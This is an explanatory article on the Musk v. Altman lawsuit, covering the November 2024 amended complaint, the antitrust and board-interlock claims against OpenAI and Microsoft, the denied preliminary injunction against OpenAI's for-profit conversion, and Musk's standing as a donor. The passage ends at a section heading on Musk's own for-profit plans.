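# Musk v. Altman: the November 2024 amended complaint and the attempt to block OpenAI's for-profit conversion

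## What was the dispute, and what did Musk change in November 2024?

*Musk v. Altman* is a lawsuit in the federal district court for Northern California over whether the leaders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke the promises they made to raise its first money as a charity. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman there in August 2024. That November, he amended his complaint to add Microsoft as a defendant and to add antitrust claims, and he asked the court to block OpenAI's planned restructuring until trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied that request in March 2025, and in May 2026 a jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late.

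### A charity with companies underneath it

Musk, Altman and nine others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Musk wanted a counterweight to Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. He and Altman co-chaired the board of OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware charity with no shareholders. Its certificate of incorporation of December 8, 2015 irrevocably dedicates its property to charitable purposes and bars any of its income from going to directors or other private persons.

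All of Musk's later claims as a donor rest on his gifts to OpenAI. His lawyers, Marc Toberoff and Jaymie Parkkinen, listed each transfer in the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024), the November 2024 version of the suit (hereafter "the amended complaint"). He gave $44,563,500 in cash between May 2016 and September 2020, and also covered office rent and donated some Tesla cars. He left the board on February 21, 2018. The public reason was that Tesla's AI work created a conflict of interest, but later reporting traced the break to a fight over who would control OpenAI. His monthly payments continued. According to the lawyers' table, about $9 million of the total reached OpenAI after he left the board, including about $5.5 million after OpenAI had publicly launched a for-profit arm.

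OpenAI launched that arm, OpenAI, L.P., on March 11, 2019. A charity cannot sell shares, and OpenAI wanted investors' capital, so it set up a "capped-profit" company in which investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, which Musk's lawyers put at 100. More companies followed, and the nonprofit controlled the main ones through a management company, OpenAI GP. Most of the staff and intellectual property moved into these companies. To show how little remained in the charity, the lawyers cited its 2022 tax return, which listed revenue of $44,485, and the $1.6 billion that OpenAI as a whole reportedly took in a year later. The two figures cover different years and different entities, but nobody disputed that the business was now in the companies rather than the charity.

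Microsoft became OpenAI's main investor, with $1 billion in 2019 and commitments of roughly $13 billion by late 2023. According to the amended complaint, it was also OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power from July 2019 and held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology from September 2020. The licence covered only technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with human-like ability across many kinds of tasks. The nonprofit's board was responsible for deciding when OpenAI had reached AGI, which gave a few directors who were unpaid or had little financial stake a say over a very large commercial relationship.

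That board used its power once, on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive for not being "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left, and Microsoft gained a non-voting board seat, which it gave up in July 2024. Musk's lawyers treated these events as proof that Microsoft ran OpenAI. But an investor with that much money at stake could have pressed hard for Altman's return without controlling the company, so the episode is better evidence of Microsoft's influence than of its control.

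In 2024 Altman began planning to remove the nonprofit's control altogether, the change known in the dispute as the conversion. He told shareholders in June that he was considering it. By the autumn OpenAI and Microsoft had hired investment banks to negotiate the size of Microsoft's stake, and OpenAI had two years to finish the conversion. In early October OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors at a valuation of $157 billion, up from about $100 billion when Musk sued in August.

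Musk's lawyers described the conversion as turning the charity itself into a for-profit. The press report they relied on made a narrower claim, that the nonprofit's board would lose control of the company. The difference matters because the amended complaint also argued that the charity was unlikely to receive much of OpenAI's profit under the old structure. The lawyers calculated that OpenAI had raised $21.9 billion, so at a cap of 100 times it would have to earn about $2.2 trillion in profit before more than a nominal 2 percent flowed back to the charity. The cap itself might rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. They called such profits implausible because forecasters expected the world market for AI to reach only $1.3 trillion in 2030. That comparison is loose, since it sets profits built up over many years against the size of a market in one year. If the lawyers were right, though, the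 charity had little income to lose, and control was the main thing of value it would lose in the conversion.

### The suits before November

Musk first sued in state court, in San Francisco Superior Court, on February 29, 2024. He alleged that when he funded OpenAI, he had secured an agreement with Altman and Brockman to keep it a nonprofit, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against ChatGPT-maker OpenAI without explanation*. He withdrew the case on June 11, the day before a scheduled hearing. His lawyers withdrew it without prejudice, which left him free to sue again, and did not indicate in the filing whether the two sides had settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2024).

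Musk sued again on August 5, 2024, this time in federal court, when the conversion was still a prediction. His lawyers, Toberoff and Parkkinen, filed the 107-page amended complaint, with 26 claims, on November 14. They gave three reasons for rewriting the case: the conversion was now under way; OpenAI and Microsoft were allegedly extracting promises from investors not to fund competitors such as Musk's own AI company, xAI (the investor restriction); and OpenAI's safety practices had gone from "shambolic" to "affirmatively harmful".

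Musk had already complained about the charity's mission and about safety. The only new kind of grievance was that OpenAI had allegedly tried to stop investors from funding its rivals. That allegation allowed him to claim an injury as a businessman and sue under antitrust law.

### Who joined, and on which side

That injury belonged mainly to xAI, which is why it became a plaintiff. Musk had launched the company in 2023, and its chatbot, Grok, competes with ChatGPT. The amended complaint says that, besides losing investors, xAI could not license OpenAI's technology because Microsoft held the exclusive rights, could not buy computing power from Microsoft on anything like OpenAI's terms, and had trouble hiring scientists whom OpenAI paid lavishly to stay. A donor alone would have struggled to claim any of these harms. But with xAI as a plaintiff, Musk was suing both as a disappointed donor and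 as the owner of a competitor, so OpenAI could answer every claim of principle by pointing to his commercial interest.

Shivon Zilis, who had advised OpenAI since 2016 and has children with Musk, joined the suit because she had served on the nonprofit's board after Musk left. She sued *derivatively*, meaning on behalf of OpenAI, Inc. itself, for wrongs that its own leaders had allegedly done to it. California law lets members of a nonprofit do this if they were members during at least part of the transaction they challenge. The plaintiffs read OpenAI's bylaws as making directors members. On that reading, Musk's membership ended in February 2018, before the for-profit companies existed, while Zilis was a member from March 11, 2019 to March 23, 2023.

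Their terms still left a gap of more than a year, during which OpenAI formed its first for-profit company, in September 2018. To address this, the lawyers alleged that Altman and Brockman had agreed on a for-profit plan "no later than February 11, 2018", ten days before Musk left. They alleged this "on information and belief", a phrase for claims that a party believes but cannot yet prove. It was also unclear whether *former* members could bring such a suit at all.

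Musk added Microsoft, OpenAI's investor, supplier and licensee, as a defendant. His lawyers accused it of helping Altman and Brockman strip the charity of its assets, and of effectively merging with OpenAI. Musk also sued Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI, Inc., and Dee (Deannah) Templeton, a Microsoft vice president who had filled Microsoft's non-voting seat on OpenAI's board. The lawyers named them in only two of the 26 claims, both about competition, because of these overlapping board roles.

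The complaint also named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a defendant, though Musk did not accuse him of anything. Under the state's law on self-dealing by charity directors, a private plaintiff cannot proceed unless the attorney general is a party to the case. Musk's side asked Bonta to join as a plaintiff, but he had not agreed by the time they filed, so they used a procedural rule that let them name him as a defendant and label him an "involuntary plaintiff". His inclusion therefore does not indicate whether California thought the claims were sound.

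### The 26 claims

The claims fall into five families.

| Family | Claims | Who brought them | Core allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and fraud | 8 | Musk | Altman and Brockman took his donations on promises they broke or never meant to keep |
| Antitrust and unfair competition | 9 | Musk and xAI | OpenAI and Microsoft worked together to hold rivals down |
| Advertising | 2 | Musk and xAI | OpenAI misled the public about its mission and the safety of its products |
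| Charity law | 5 | Musk for himself; Musk and Zilis for OpenAI, Inc. | OpenAI's leaders turned charitable property to private profit |
| Racketeering | 2 | Musk and xAI | The defendants ran a long scheme of fraud by email and bank transfer |

Many of the claims apply different laws to the same facts. In the contract claims, for example, a single donation from 2017 is Musk's side of a bargain, which the lawyers pieced together from emails and corporate documents because there was no single signed agreement. In the fraud claims, it is money that Altman and Brockman obtained by lying about their plans. In the claims under charity law, it is held in a charitable trust, so OpenAI must use it for the purpose Musk gave it for. In the racketeering claims, the bank transfer is one act in a pattern of wire fraud. Pleading alternative theories like this is ordinary practice, and it meant that Musk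 could lose on most of them and still win the case.

The main addition was a very broad set of antitrust claims. Musk's lawyers alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft together held about 69 percent of the world market for generative AI at the end of 2023, sold their products below cost, overpaid scientists to keep them from rivals, and swapped confidential information. One of the claims relied on California's unfair competition statute, which covers violations of almost any other law. The lawyers used it to allege tax fraud, failure to notify regulators of a merger, and the copying of 209,707 works from *The New York Times*, which was not a party to Musk's suit.

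Musk's antitrust and racketeering claims allow triple damages. Those claims and one of his two advertising claims are federal, which gave the court authority to hear the case, including the contract and charity claims that arise under state law. For his original grievance, Musk mainly asked the court to hold the defendants' gains in trust for the charity and to void any contract that conflicted with its purposes.

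### The safety allegations

Musk's lawyers devoted a good part of the amended complaint to safety, and much of their evidence was a list of people who had left OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned in May 2024. They had led the "Superalignment" team, which was meant to manage the risk that advanced AI could disempower or kill humanity. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo resigned because he no longer trusted the leadership to handle AGI responsibly. Carroll Wainwright, another researcher, worried that the nonprofit's board could not control a subsidiary with such a strong incentive to maximise profit. In October Miles Brundage, a policy adviser, left and disclosed that OpenAI was disbanding its AGI Readiness team.

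The lawyers claimed, again "on information and belief", that these resignations were largely a protest against the pursuit of profit. Some of the departures support this better than others. Leike, Kokotajlo and Wainwright criticised OpenAI directly, and Wainwright was worried about the structure in dispute. Brundage said that neither OpenAI "nor any other frontier lab" was ready for AGI, a criticism of the whole industry, presumably including xAI. John Schulman, a co-founder who moved to the rival laboratory Anthropic, said he wanted to deepen his work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The lawyers quoted no reason for the departure of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

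The plaintiffs also made more specific allegations about OpenAI's products and military work. They wrote that safety staff had nine days to test the model GPT-4o in May 2024, despite pleading for more, because executives wanted to release it a day before Google's developer conference. Altman reportedly pushed out another model, o1, in September to impress investors before the funding round, although OpenAI had rated it "medium risk" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the highest level it had publicly acknowledged for any model. Whisper, a transcription tool, allegedly inserted invented text into patients' medical records. The plaintiffs also wrote that OpenAI dropped a ban on "weapons development" and "military and warfare" from its usage policies in January 2024, and reportedly won its first contract with a combat division of the Department of Defense in October.

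Most of these allegations came from press reports, and Musk's side had not yet had access to OpenAI's internal records. None of the 26 claims was for making unsafe AI as such. Legally, the allegations served mainly as evidence that OpenAI had broken a promise to Musk to make safety "a first-class requirement", or had deceived customers who believed its statements about safety.

A court deciding whether to halt conduct before trial has to consider the public interest. In the *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024), Toberoff also argued that "the public would benefit from OpenAI slowing down its frenetic pace", even if OpenAI were breaking no law. Many people who work on AI risk would agree, but the argument was awkward coming from Musk, whose company xAI was competing in the same market and stood to gain from any delay to its largest rival. The motion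 also didn't request anything that bore directly on safety, such as longer testing or a halt to a release.

OpenAI publicly dismissed the amended complaint as baseless and overreaching. In April 2025 it countersued, accusing Musk of using bad-faith tactics to slow OpenAI down for his own benefit.

### The request to freeze the conversion

Toberoff filed the injunction motion on November 29, 2024, fifteen days after the amended complaint. (Some press reports date it to December.) A preliminary injunction is a court order that stops conduct before trial, when neither side has yet proved anything. For that reason he left most of the 26 claims aside and relied on four for which, he argued, the public record alone was enough. He asked the court to bar the defendants, until the case ended, from:

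1. making or enforcing agreements with investors not to fund OpenAI's competitors;
2. having interlocking directorates (one person or company on the boards of two competing corporations), or benefiting from sensitive information gained through those between Microsoft and OpenAI;
3. taking any step toward the conversion, or transferring OpenAI's material assets, including its intellectual property;
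4. causing OpenAI, Inc. to do business with any entity in which a defendant had a material financial interest.

Read literally, the last of these would have stopped the charity from contracting with its own subsidiaries, because Microsoft was a defendant and held a large stake in OpenAI's for-profit arm. The motion shows that this breadth was intentional, since Toberoff also wanted those subsidiaries to stop accepting new funding.

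To get any of it, Musk's side had to meet the test from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 2008 Supreme Court case about the Navy's use of sonar in waters with whales. The party asking must show four things:

- it will probably win on the merits at trial (likelihood of success);
- without the order it will probably suffer irreparable harm, meaning injury that money or a later judgment could not put right;
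- the balance of hardships between the two sides tips in its favour;
- an injunction would serve the public interest.

In *Winter*, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, rejecting a looser rule under which a possibility of harm could be enough.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind judges in California, also accepts a second test, set out in *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011). If the balance of hardships tips *sharply* in the plaintiff's favour, the plaintiff need only raise "serious questions going to the merits", a lower bar than showing a probable win. Irreparable harm must still be likely, and the order must still be in the public interest. Toberoff claimed to satisfy both tests. The second helped him most where the law was unsettled, such as on whether donors and former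 members can sue. A request without proof of irreparable harm would fail under either test, and because each of the four requests rested on a separate legal claim, he had to justify each one separately.

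## Did OpenAI and Microsoft unlawfully keep money and information from rivals?

Musk and xAI based the first two requests on federal antitrust law. They alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had kept investors' money from competitors and had shared confidential information through people with seats on both boards. Gonzalez Rogers refused both requests. She found that xAI had too little evidence for the claim about investors' money, and that both people with shared board seats had left before the plaintiffs sued.

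### The alleged condition on investors

The first allegation came from an October 3, 2024 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had asked investors in that month's funding round to avoid backing rivals such as Anthropic and xAI. In a passage that Musk's lawyers copied into the amended complaint, a person with knowledge of the deal said that more investors wanted shares than OpenAI had room for, so it could offer them an allocation and expect them not to commit to competitors. The lawyers added that Altman had imposed this condition "at the urging of" the other defendants. In *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, Toberoff wrote that at least one major investor in the round had since declined to invest in xAI.

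Exclusive deals are common and often lawful. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", but the Supreme Court reads it as covering only unreasonable ones. Courts usually apply a "rule of reason", studying the market and the agreement's actual effect on competition. They condemn a few kinds of agreement *per se*, without that study, because such agreements almost always do harm. One of these is the group boycott, in which competitors agree to cut a rival off from suppliers, customers or capital. Toberoff needed the per se rule because he could hardly prove market effects from newspaper reports. To use it, he had to show a *horizontal* agreement, meaning one between firms that compete with each other.

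Toberoff first argued that the agreement was between OpenAI and Microsoft. Both compete with xAI, every AI startup needs capital, and the two companies had allegedly persuaded investors not to fund xAI. Microsoft had put about $750 million into the funding round, and its annual report for the year to June 2024 listed OpenAI as a competitor for the first time. Toberoff reasoned that if the companies were independent, they had conspired, and if they were really one enterprise, they had merged without regulatory review. But two independent companies can take part in the same funding round without agreeing on the terms that one of them sets for the other investors. According to the amended complaint, Microsoft was also spending billions on other AI companies, which the lawyers did not name. That spending is hard to reconcile with a plan to deprive OpenAI's competitors of capital.

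His second theory did not need Microsoft at all. In a "hub-and-spoke" boycott, one dominant firm (the hub) presses firms at another level of the supply chain (the spokes) to shun a rival, and the spokes agree among themselves to do it. Here OpenAI would be the hub and its investors the spokes. Toberoff had no record of investors discussing xAI with each other, so he inferred an agreement from their incentives:

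- An investor who promises not to fund xAI gives up the chance to spread its bets across several AI companies.
- If other investors keep that freedom, the one who promised is at a disadvantage.
- So no investor would accept the limit unless all the others did too.

The Ninth Circuit treats conduct that benefits a company only if others do the same as strong circumstantial evidence of conspiracy. But the *Financial Times*' source had already given a different reason for investors to accept OpenAI's terms. OpenAI shares were scarce, and an investor who wanted them enough would agree not to invest in xAI whatever the others did.

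Toberoff's fallback argument relied on *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a Supreme Court case about a buying cooperative. Under that case, a boycott can be unlawful per se if dominant firms cut a rival off from something it needs to compete and have no plausible efficiency reason for doing so. He based the claim of dominance on the amended complaint's estimate that OpenAI and Microsoft held nearly 70 percent of the generative AI market, against 8 percent for Amazon Web Services, the next largest company. The estimate was nine months out of date by the funding round. It also combines the two companies, while the hub-and-spoke theory required OpenAI's own share. And Amazon made none of the eight products that the lawyers listed as the market's leading examples, so the figure may describe a different market from the one in the complaint.

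### The hearing and Altman's declaration

OpenAI and Microsoft filed their answers in December 2024. OpenAI denied any conspiracy, and Microsoft said the two companies were independent and "compete vigorously", according to The Star's *OpenAI fires back at Elon Musk bid to block for-profit conversion* (2024). They also argued that the market for AI funding remained robust, as Law360's *Altman, Microsoft Downplay Market Power In Musk Injunction Move* (2024) reported. Microsoft's answer helped it against the charge of a secret merger, but made it harder to deny that the two companies were competitors, which was one of the things the plaintiffs had to show in their claim about the boards.

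Gonzalez Rogers heard the motion in Oakland on February 4, 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025) describes three hours of mostly sceptical questioning. She said she had last granted a preliminary injunction in 2020, in *Epic Games v. Apple*, and that Toberoff's proposed wording "would effectively have me running the business". She thought the state-law claims were probably plausible but was "not so sure" about the antitrust claims.

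She mainly doubted the claim of irreparable harm, which she called "a stretch", because Musk had already raised $11 billion for xAI and the industry was changing from day to day. She described the dispute as "billionaires versus billionaires". Toberoff replied that the speed of change made the harm worse, because AI companies need billions just to keep running and early losses compound. He said OpenAI and Microsoft were trying to "strangle competitors in the crib".

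Gonzalez Rogers also repeatedly asked Toberoff what evidence he had of a deal with Microsoft. Toberoff responded by asking why Altman had not given a sworn denial. "That's fair. Where is it?" the judge asked OpenAI's lawyers, according to Courthouse News' *Federal judge expects Musk-OpenAI lawsuit will go to trial* (2025). Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, said none was needed because Altman had already denied the accusation in a public interview. Gonzalez Rogers told OpenAI to file a sworn denial by the end of the week.

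Altman swore that he had not told any investor in the October round that they could invest only if they stayed out of competitors, and that to his knowledge nobody else at OpenAI had either. OpenAI had told certain investors who would have continuing access to its confidential information that it would have to end that access if they made "non-passive" investments in competitors, roughly those that come with an active role in the company. He called this standard practice in the industry.

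Altman's denial was narrower than it first appears. In the passage that the judge later quoted, he denied setting a condition on investing, but he did not deny asking investors to stay away from rivals, which was the opening claim of the *Financial Times* story. He also confirmed that backing a rival could have consequences. Still, the rule he described is much easier to defend than the one Musk alleged, because an investor could keep its OpenAI shares and put money into xAI, as long as it did not receive OpenAI's secrets while helping to run a competitor.

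### Why the first request failed

On March 4, Gonzalez Rogers ruled in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). She first dismissed Musk's own claim for lack of standing, because the alleged injury was to the fundraising of xAI, which is legally separate from him. At the hearing, she had warned Toberoff that treating the two as one was "quite dangerous" for his client, since it could expose Musk personally to the company's liabilities. Toberoff had confirmed that he did not mean to argue that they were the same. She therefore considered only xAI's claim.

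xAI's evidence consisted of three news articles, from the *Financial Times*, Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal*. A court may consider hearsay at this early stage, but she gave the articles little weight, and xAI admitted that it could not produce a declaration from a single investor. It had sent in declarations with its final brief, including one from its chief financial officer. He said that a "renowned institutional investor" had told him of the restriction, and that another investor had refused to fund xAI because of it. The judge disregarded these because they had arrived too late for the defendants to answer. Several of the statements described the restriction as "common knowledge" among investors, which made it hard for xAI to explain why it had not filed them in November. She added that they would not have changed the result, since they were either hearsay or accounts of ordinary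 investment practice.

The investors' silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who held OpenAI shares, or hoped to, had good reason not to testify for Musk. But xAI chose to ask for an injunction before it could compel anyone to testify, so the lack of testimony still counted against it.

xAI also had nothing to show that Microsoft had agreed to a boycott. The articles mentioned Microsoft only in passing, as an investor. And xAI had not rebutted OpenAI's business reason for preferring committed investors. OpenAI had argued that experienced venture capital firms are more useful to a young company when it can share sensitive information with them, and that a firm deeply involved with a competitor could misuse it. The judge did not decide whether this was OpenAI's real motive. She called the question of who would win "debatable" and concluded that xAI had not shown it was likely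 to.

A debatable claim might have been enough under the looser of the two injunction tests, but xAI would still have had to prove irreparable harm, and it did not. It offered a second-hand account of one investor's refusal and did not deny that it had raised over $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors. xAI might have raised more without the restriction, but that total makes it hard to believe that it was being shut out of the market. To support its argument that early leads in AI become permanent, xAI cited only a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about OpenAI's "two-year lead".

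The weakest part of the ruling is its treatment of the hub-and-spoke theory. Gonzalez Rogers noted that there was no "direct evidence" of a horizontal agreement, but she did not discuss Toberoff's attempt to prove one indirectly from the investors' incentives. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, the two agencies that enforce federal antitrust law, had written in their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), filed on January 10, that a tacit agreement is enough and that a court may infer one from conduct. They also wrote that a boycott can be unlawful even if the victim finds money elsewhere. Neither point would have saved the request, because the judge used the $11 billion to assess irreparable harm rather than to excuse a boycott, and inferring why investors accepted a condition requires reliable evidence that OpenAI imposed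 one.

Later events don't settle whether OpenAI kept investors from funding rivals. Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* reported in February 2026 that Sequoia Capital and Altimeter Capital, both OpenAI investors, were expected to invest in Anthropic. By then, at least, OpenAI's backers could fund a leading rival. The article also said investors had once considered it taboo to back competing startups, so some may have stayed away from xAI in 2024 without OpenAI asking them to.

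xAI's claim survived the ruling, because the judge had refused only the injunction. It played no part in the 2026 trial, where, as OpenAI (2026) noted in a court filing, Microsoft was a defendant only to a claim of aiding a breach of charitable trust.

### Hoffman, Templeton and the two boards

Section 8 of the Clayton Act bans interlocking directorates, in which the same person serves as a director or officer of two competing corporations, when the corporations are above a modest size. A plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the overlap harmed competition. Congress wanted to remove the opportunity for rivals to coordinate or exchange secrets before they could use it.

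The plaintiffs complained of two overlaps between Microsoft and OpenAI's board. Hoffman had been a Microsoft director since 2017 and served on OpenAI's board from March 2018 to March 2023. Templeton was Microsoft's non-voting observer on OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024. Hoffman's case was simple if the companies were competitors, since he was a voting member of both boards. Templeton's raised the unsettled question of whether someone who attends board meetings but cannot vote is a "director".

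Toberoff conceded that no court seemed to have decided whether Section 8 covers board observers. He argued that the law's purpose supports including them, because an observer hears the same confidential discussions as a voting director and can report them to her employer just as easily. Congress had defined "officer" in the statute but not "director", which he said left courts room to include observers. He also quoted Nadella, who said after Altman's dismissal that Microsoft would never again "get surprised like this". Eight days later Microsoft had its observer seat. Courts applying other laws, however, have held that non-voting directors are not liable as directors. Toberoff answered that liability for a board's decisions depends on the power to make them, while Section 8 addresses the chance to collude.

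The judge seemed to agree with him at the hearing. *Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn't stopped* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025) reported that she had "significant concerns" about both overlaps. The judge said Templeton had no reason to sit there except to pass on what she heard, "which is why she actually should not be there".

The agencies were more guarded, telling the court that the title of observer does not by itself exempt anyone from Section 8, but that an observer "may be" a director "in certain circumstances", depending on the facts. The law firm Cadwalader summarised their position more strongly, as treating observers like directors and officers. Gonzalez Rogers did not have to choose between these readings because she decided the claim on timing.

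### Why their departure ended the claim

Both overlaps had ended before the plaintiffs filed the amended complaint in November 2024. Hoffman had left OpenAI's board twenty months earlier and Templeton four months earlier. The defendants argued that an injunction would have nothing left to stop.

Toberoff relied on the rule that defendants cannot escape judgment by pausing their misconduct. In *United States v. W.T. Grant* (1953), a director with overlapping board seats resigned soon after the government sued. The Supreme Court held that his resignation did not automatically end the case, since he would be "free to return to his old ways". *TRW v. Federal Trade Commission* (1981) was even closer to Musk's situation. The director had resigned before the commission filed its complaint and had given sworn assurances about the future, but the Ninth Circuit let the case continue.

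Gonzalez Rogers answered that these cases were about mootness, while the plaintiffs' problem was standing. A plaintiff must have standing when the claim begins, and one who wants an injunction must show a current or imminent injury. Mootness arises later, when the defendant stops the conduct and asks the court to dismiss a case that was valid at the start. The defendant must then show that the conduct will not recur, which is very hard to do.

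She drew this distinction from two later Supreme Court decisions. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), the Court refused to let plaintiffs use the presumption that a defendant will resume its conduct as a substitute for a real injury when the suit began, saying that this "makes a sword out of a shield". In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Court set out the two burdens separately. *W.T. Grant* did not help Musk and xAI because the director in that case had resigned after the suit began. The judge concluded that she could not follow *TRW* on this point without contradicting the newer decisions.

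The plaintiffs could still have shown that a new overlap was imminent. They offered articles and interviews in which Hoffman seemed unhappy about having to leave OpenAI's board, but the judge did not think his regret amounted to a threat. She denied the injunction and dismissed the Section 8 claim altogether, which she had not done with xAI's boycott claim. Including the Section 8 claim in Musk's first federal complaint, in August 2024, would not have solved the problem, because Templeton had left in July.

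### What the federal agencies had argued

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had told the court that a resignation is not enough by itself to moot a Section 8 claim, and asked the judge to "avoid holding otherwise". They took no position on Musk's factual claims or on whether he should get his injunction. Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns* suggested that their filing could make it harder for OpenAI to resist the injunction.

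The agencies' filing had no visible effect on the ruling. Gonzalez Rogers did not mention it in her order, though she did not strictly contradict it either, since the agencies had written about mootness and she ruled on standing. They had relied heavily on *TRW* without discussing *Steel Co.* or *Laidlaw*, so their filing did not address the reasoning she adopted. For private competitors, the result is much the same as if she had rejected the agencies' view. They cannot sue for an injunction after an overlap has ended unless some injury continues or another overlap is about to begin. The ruling is less of a threat to the agencies themselves, because they brought *W.T. Grant* and *TRW* as public enforcers, who do not need to show a personal injury as xAI did.

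They had, however, made an argument that bears directly on standing, which is that if competitors use a shared director to exchange sensitive information, the damage can last for as long as they keep the information and it stays sensitive. The plaintiffs had alleged this kind of continuing harm. Their complaint mentions customer lists, pricing data and research, and Toberoff had asked the court to bar Microsoft, OpenAI and Hoffman from using what they had learned. In *Steel Co.* the Supreme Court left room for standing based on past conduct with "continuing, present adverse effects". Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the plaintiffs could not show an injury when they filed, but she didn't explain why retained information would not count as one.

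This is the strongest objection to her ruling on the boards, though it might not have won the injunction. Toberoff showed that Hoffman and Templeton still had senior roles at Microsoft and could use what they knew, but he did not identify a secret that either had used against xAI. Microsoft was also OpenAI's licensee and main supplier of computing power, so what it learned in the boardroom would have been hard to separate from what its contracts entitled it to know.

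The FTC had also argued that overlapping boards can violate the ban on unfair competition in its own statute, and therefore California's similar law. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the filing but rejected this part of it, as did fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak. He wrote that a ruling on California law could not affect the FTC's powers. The argument had little to do with the injunction, because Toberoff had not based his request on the California statute.

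The filing had more effect on other companies' lawyers than on this case. In November 2025, eight months after the judge dismissed the claim, Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny's Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* (2025) still cited the filing as a sign that the agencies meant to enforce Section 8 broadly, and advised boards to check for their own overlaps.

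## Could Musk, as a donor, stop OpenAI's conversion?

Musk came closest to winning with his third request, to freeze the conversion. He argued that he had given OpenAI money on the understanding that it would stay a nonprofit, so its leaders would break a legal duty by converting it. Gonzalez Rogers called his chance of proving this a "toss-up" and refused the injunction, although she accepted that he could sue as a donor. She rejected his fourth request, about Altman's alleged self-dealing, because Musk and Zilis were no longer members of OpenAI, Inc.

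### When a donor can enforce a gift

People who give money to a charity usually lose any legal say over it. *A Charitable Catch-22*, an article on private suits against charities in California, explains that traditionally only the attorney general could sue over a misused gift, with limited exceptions. To get around that rule, Toberoff relied mainly on a 2005 case about a professorship.

In July 2000 the L.B. Research and Education Foundation gave the UCLA Foundation $1 million for a chair in cardiothoracic surgery. The signed agreement set out the professor's qualifications and the research the money would support. If UCLA broke the terms, the money would go to the University of California, San Francisco. The donor sued in 2003, alleging that UCLA had chosen someone unqualified. The trial court ruled that only the attorney general could bring such a case, but the California Court of Appeal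 reversed that ruling.

In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, Vogel (2005), writing for that court, distinguished a charitable trust from a conditional gift. A donor creates a trust by showing an intention to do so and handing over property for a charitable purpose. The recipient then has a legally enforceable duty to use the property for that purpose. The recipient of a conditional gift owns the property outright but forfeits it to the donor or someone else if it breaks the condition. Forfeiture is harsh and may not produce the public benefit the donor wanted, so courts prefer to find a trust unless the document expressly provides for forfeiture. Vogel held that the UCLA agreement was a conditional gift, and added that the donor could have sued even if the agreement had created a trust.

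Toberoff argued both theories, but the second suited his client better because Musk had no document with a forfeiture clause. Vogel's remark about trusts was dicta, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *Donor Standing to Sue to Enforce Terms of Donation* pointed out. She did not need it to decide the case, so it does not bind later courts. She also ruled before either side had presented evidence and had to read any ambiguity in the donor's favour. Toberoff wrote in *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* that the UCLA grant was "in no material way different" from Musk's gifts. But UCLA had signed its donor's terms, whereas Musk had to piece his together from emails.

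### The founding emails

In its March 2025 order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California listed seven email exchanges from 2015 to 2017 and some of Musk's later posts on X. They vary a lot in value as evidence. In June 2015 Altman described his plans to Musk, including a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk replied "Agree on all". In April 2016 Musk wrote that the founders had created OpenAI so that no one company or person would control AI. Both show a shared charitable aim. But another email is about how much stress DeepMind was causing Musk, and his angry posts from 2023 and 2024 are weak evidence of what he and Altman had agreed years earlier.

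Musk's best evidence is an exchange from September 20, 2017, in which he told his co-founders either to leave and start something themselves or to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they had "made a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he would be a fool giving them free money for a startup. Musk kept donating after Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

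This looks like a donor setting a condition and a charity accepting it, but the wording is ambiguous. "A firm commitment to stay" could mean a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit for good, or only a promise by the co-founders not to leave. Altman expressed enthusiasm but promised nothing about the future. In *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, Meyer (2025) quoted Geeta Kohli Tewari, a Delaware Law School professor, who asked whether Altman's reply was "an illusory promise", one that commits the speaker to nothing.

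The email's date is also a problem for Musk. Toberoff argued that Musk had made his intention clear "no later than" that email, and that he gave at least $10,275,000 in cash afterwards. That is less than a quarter of the total, which the judge put at more than $44 million. For the rest, Musk had to rely on earlier, vaguer emails.

### Musk's own plans for a for-profit

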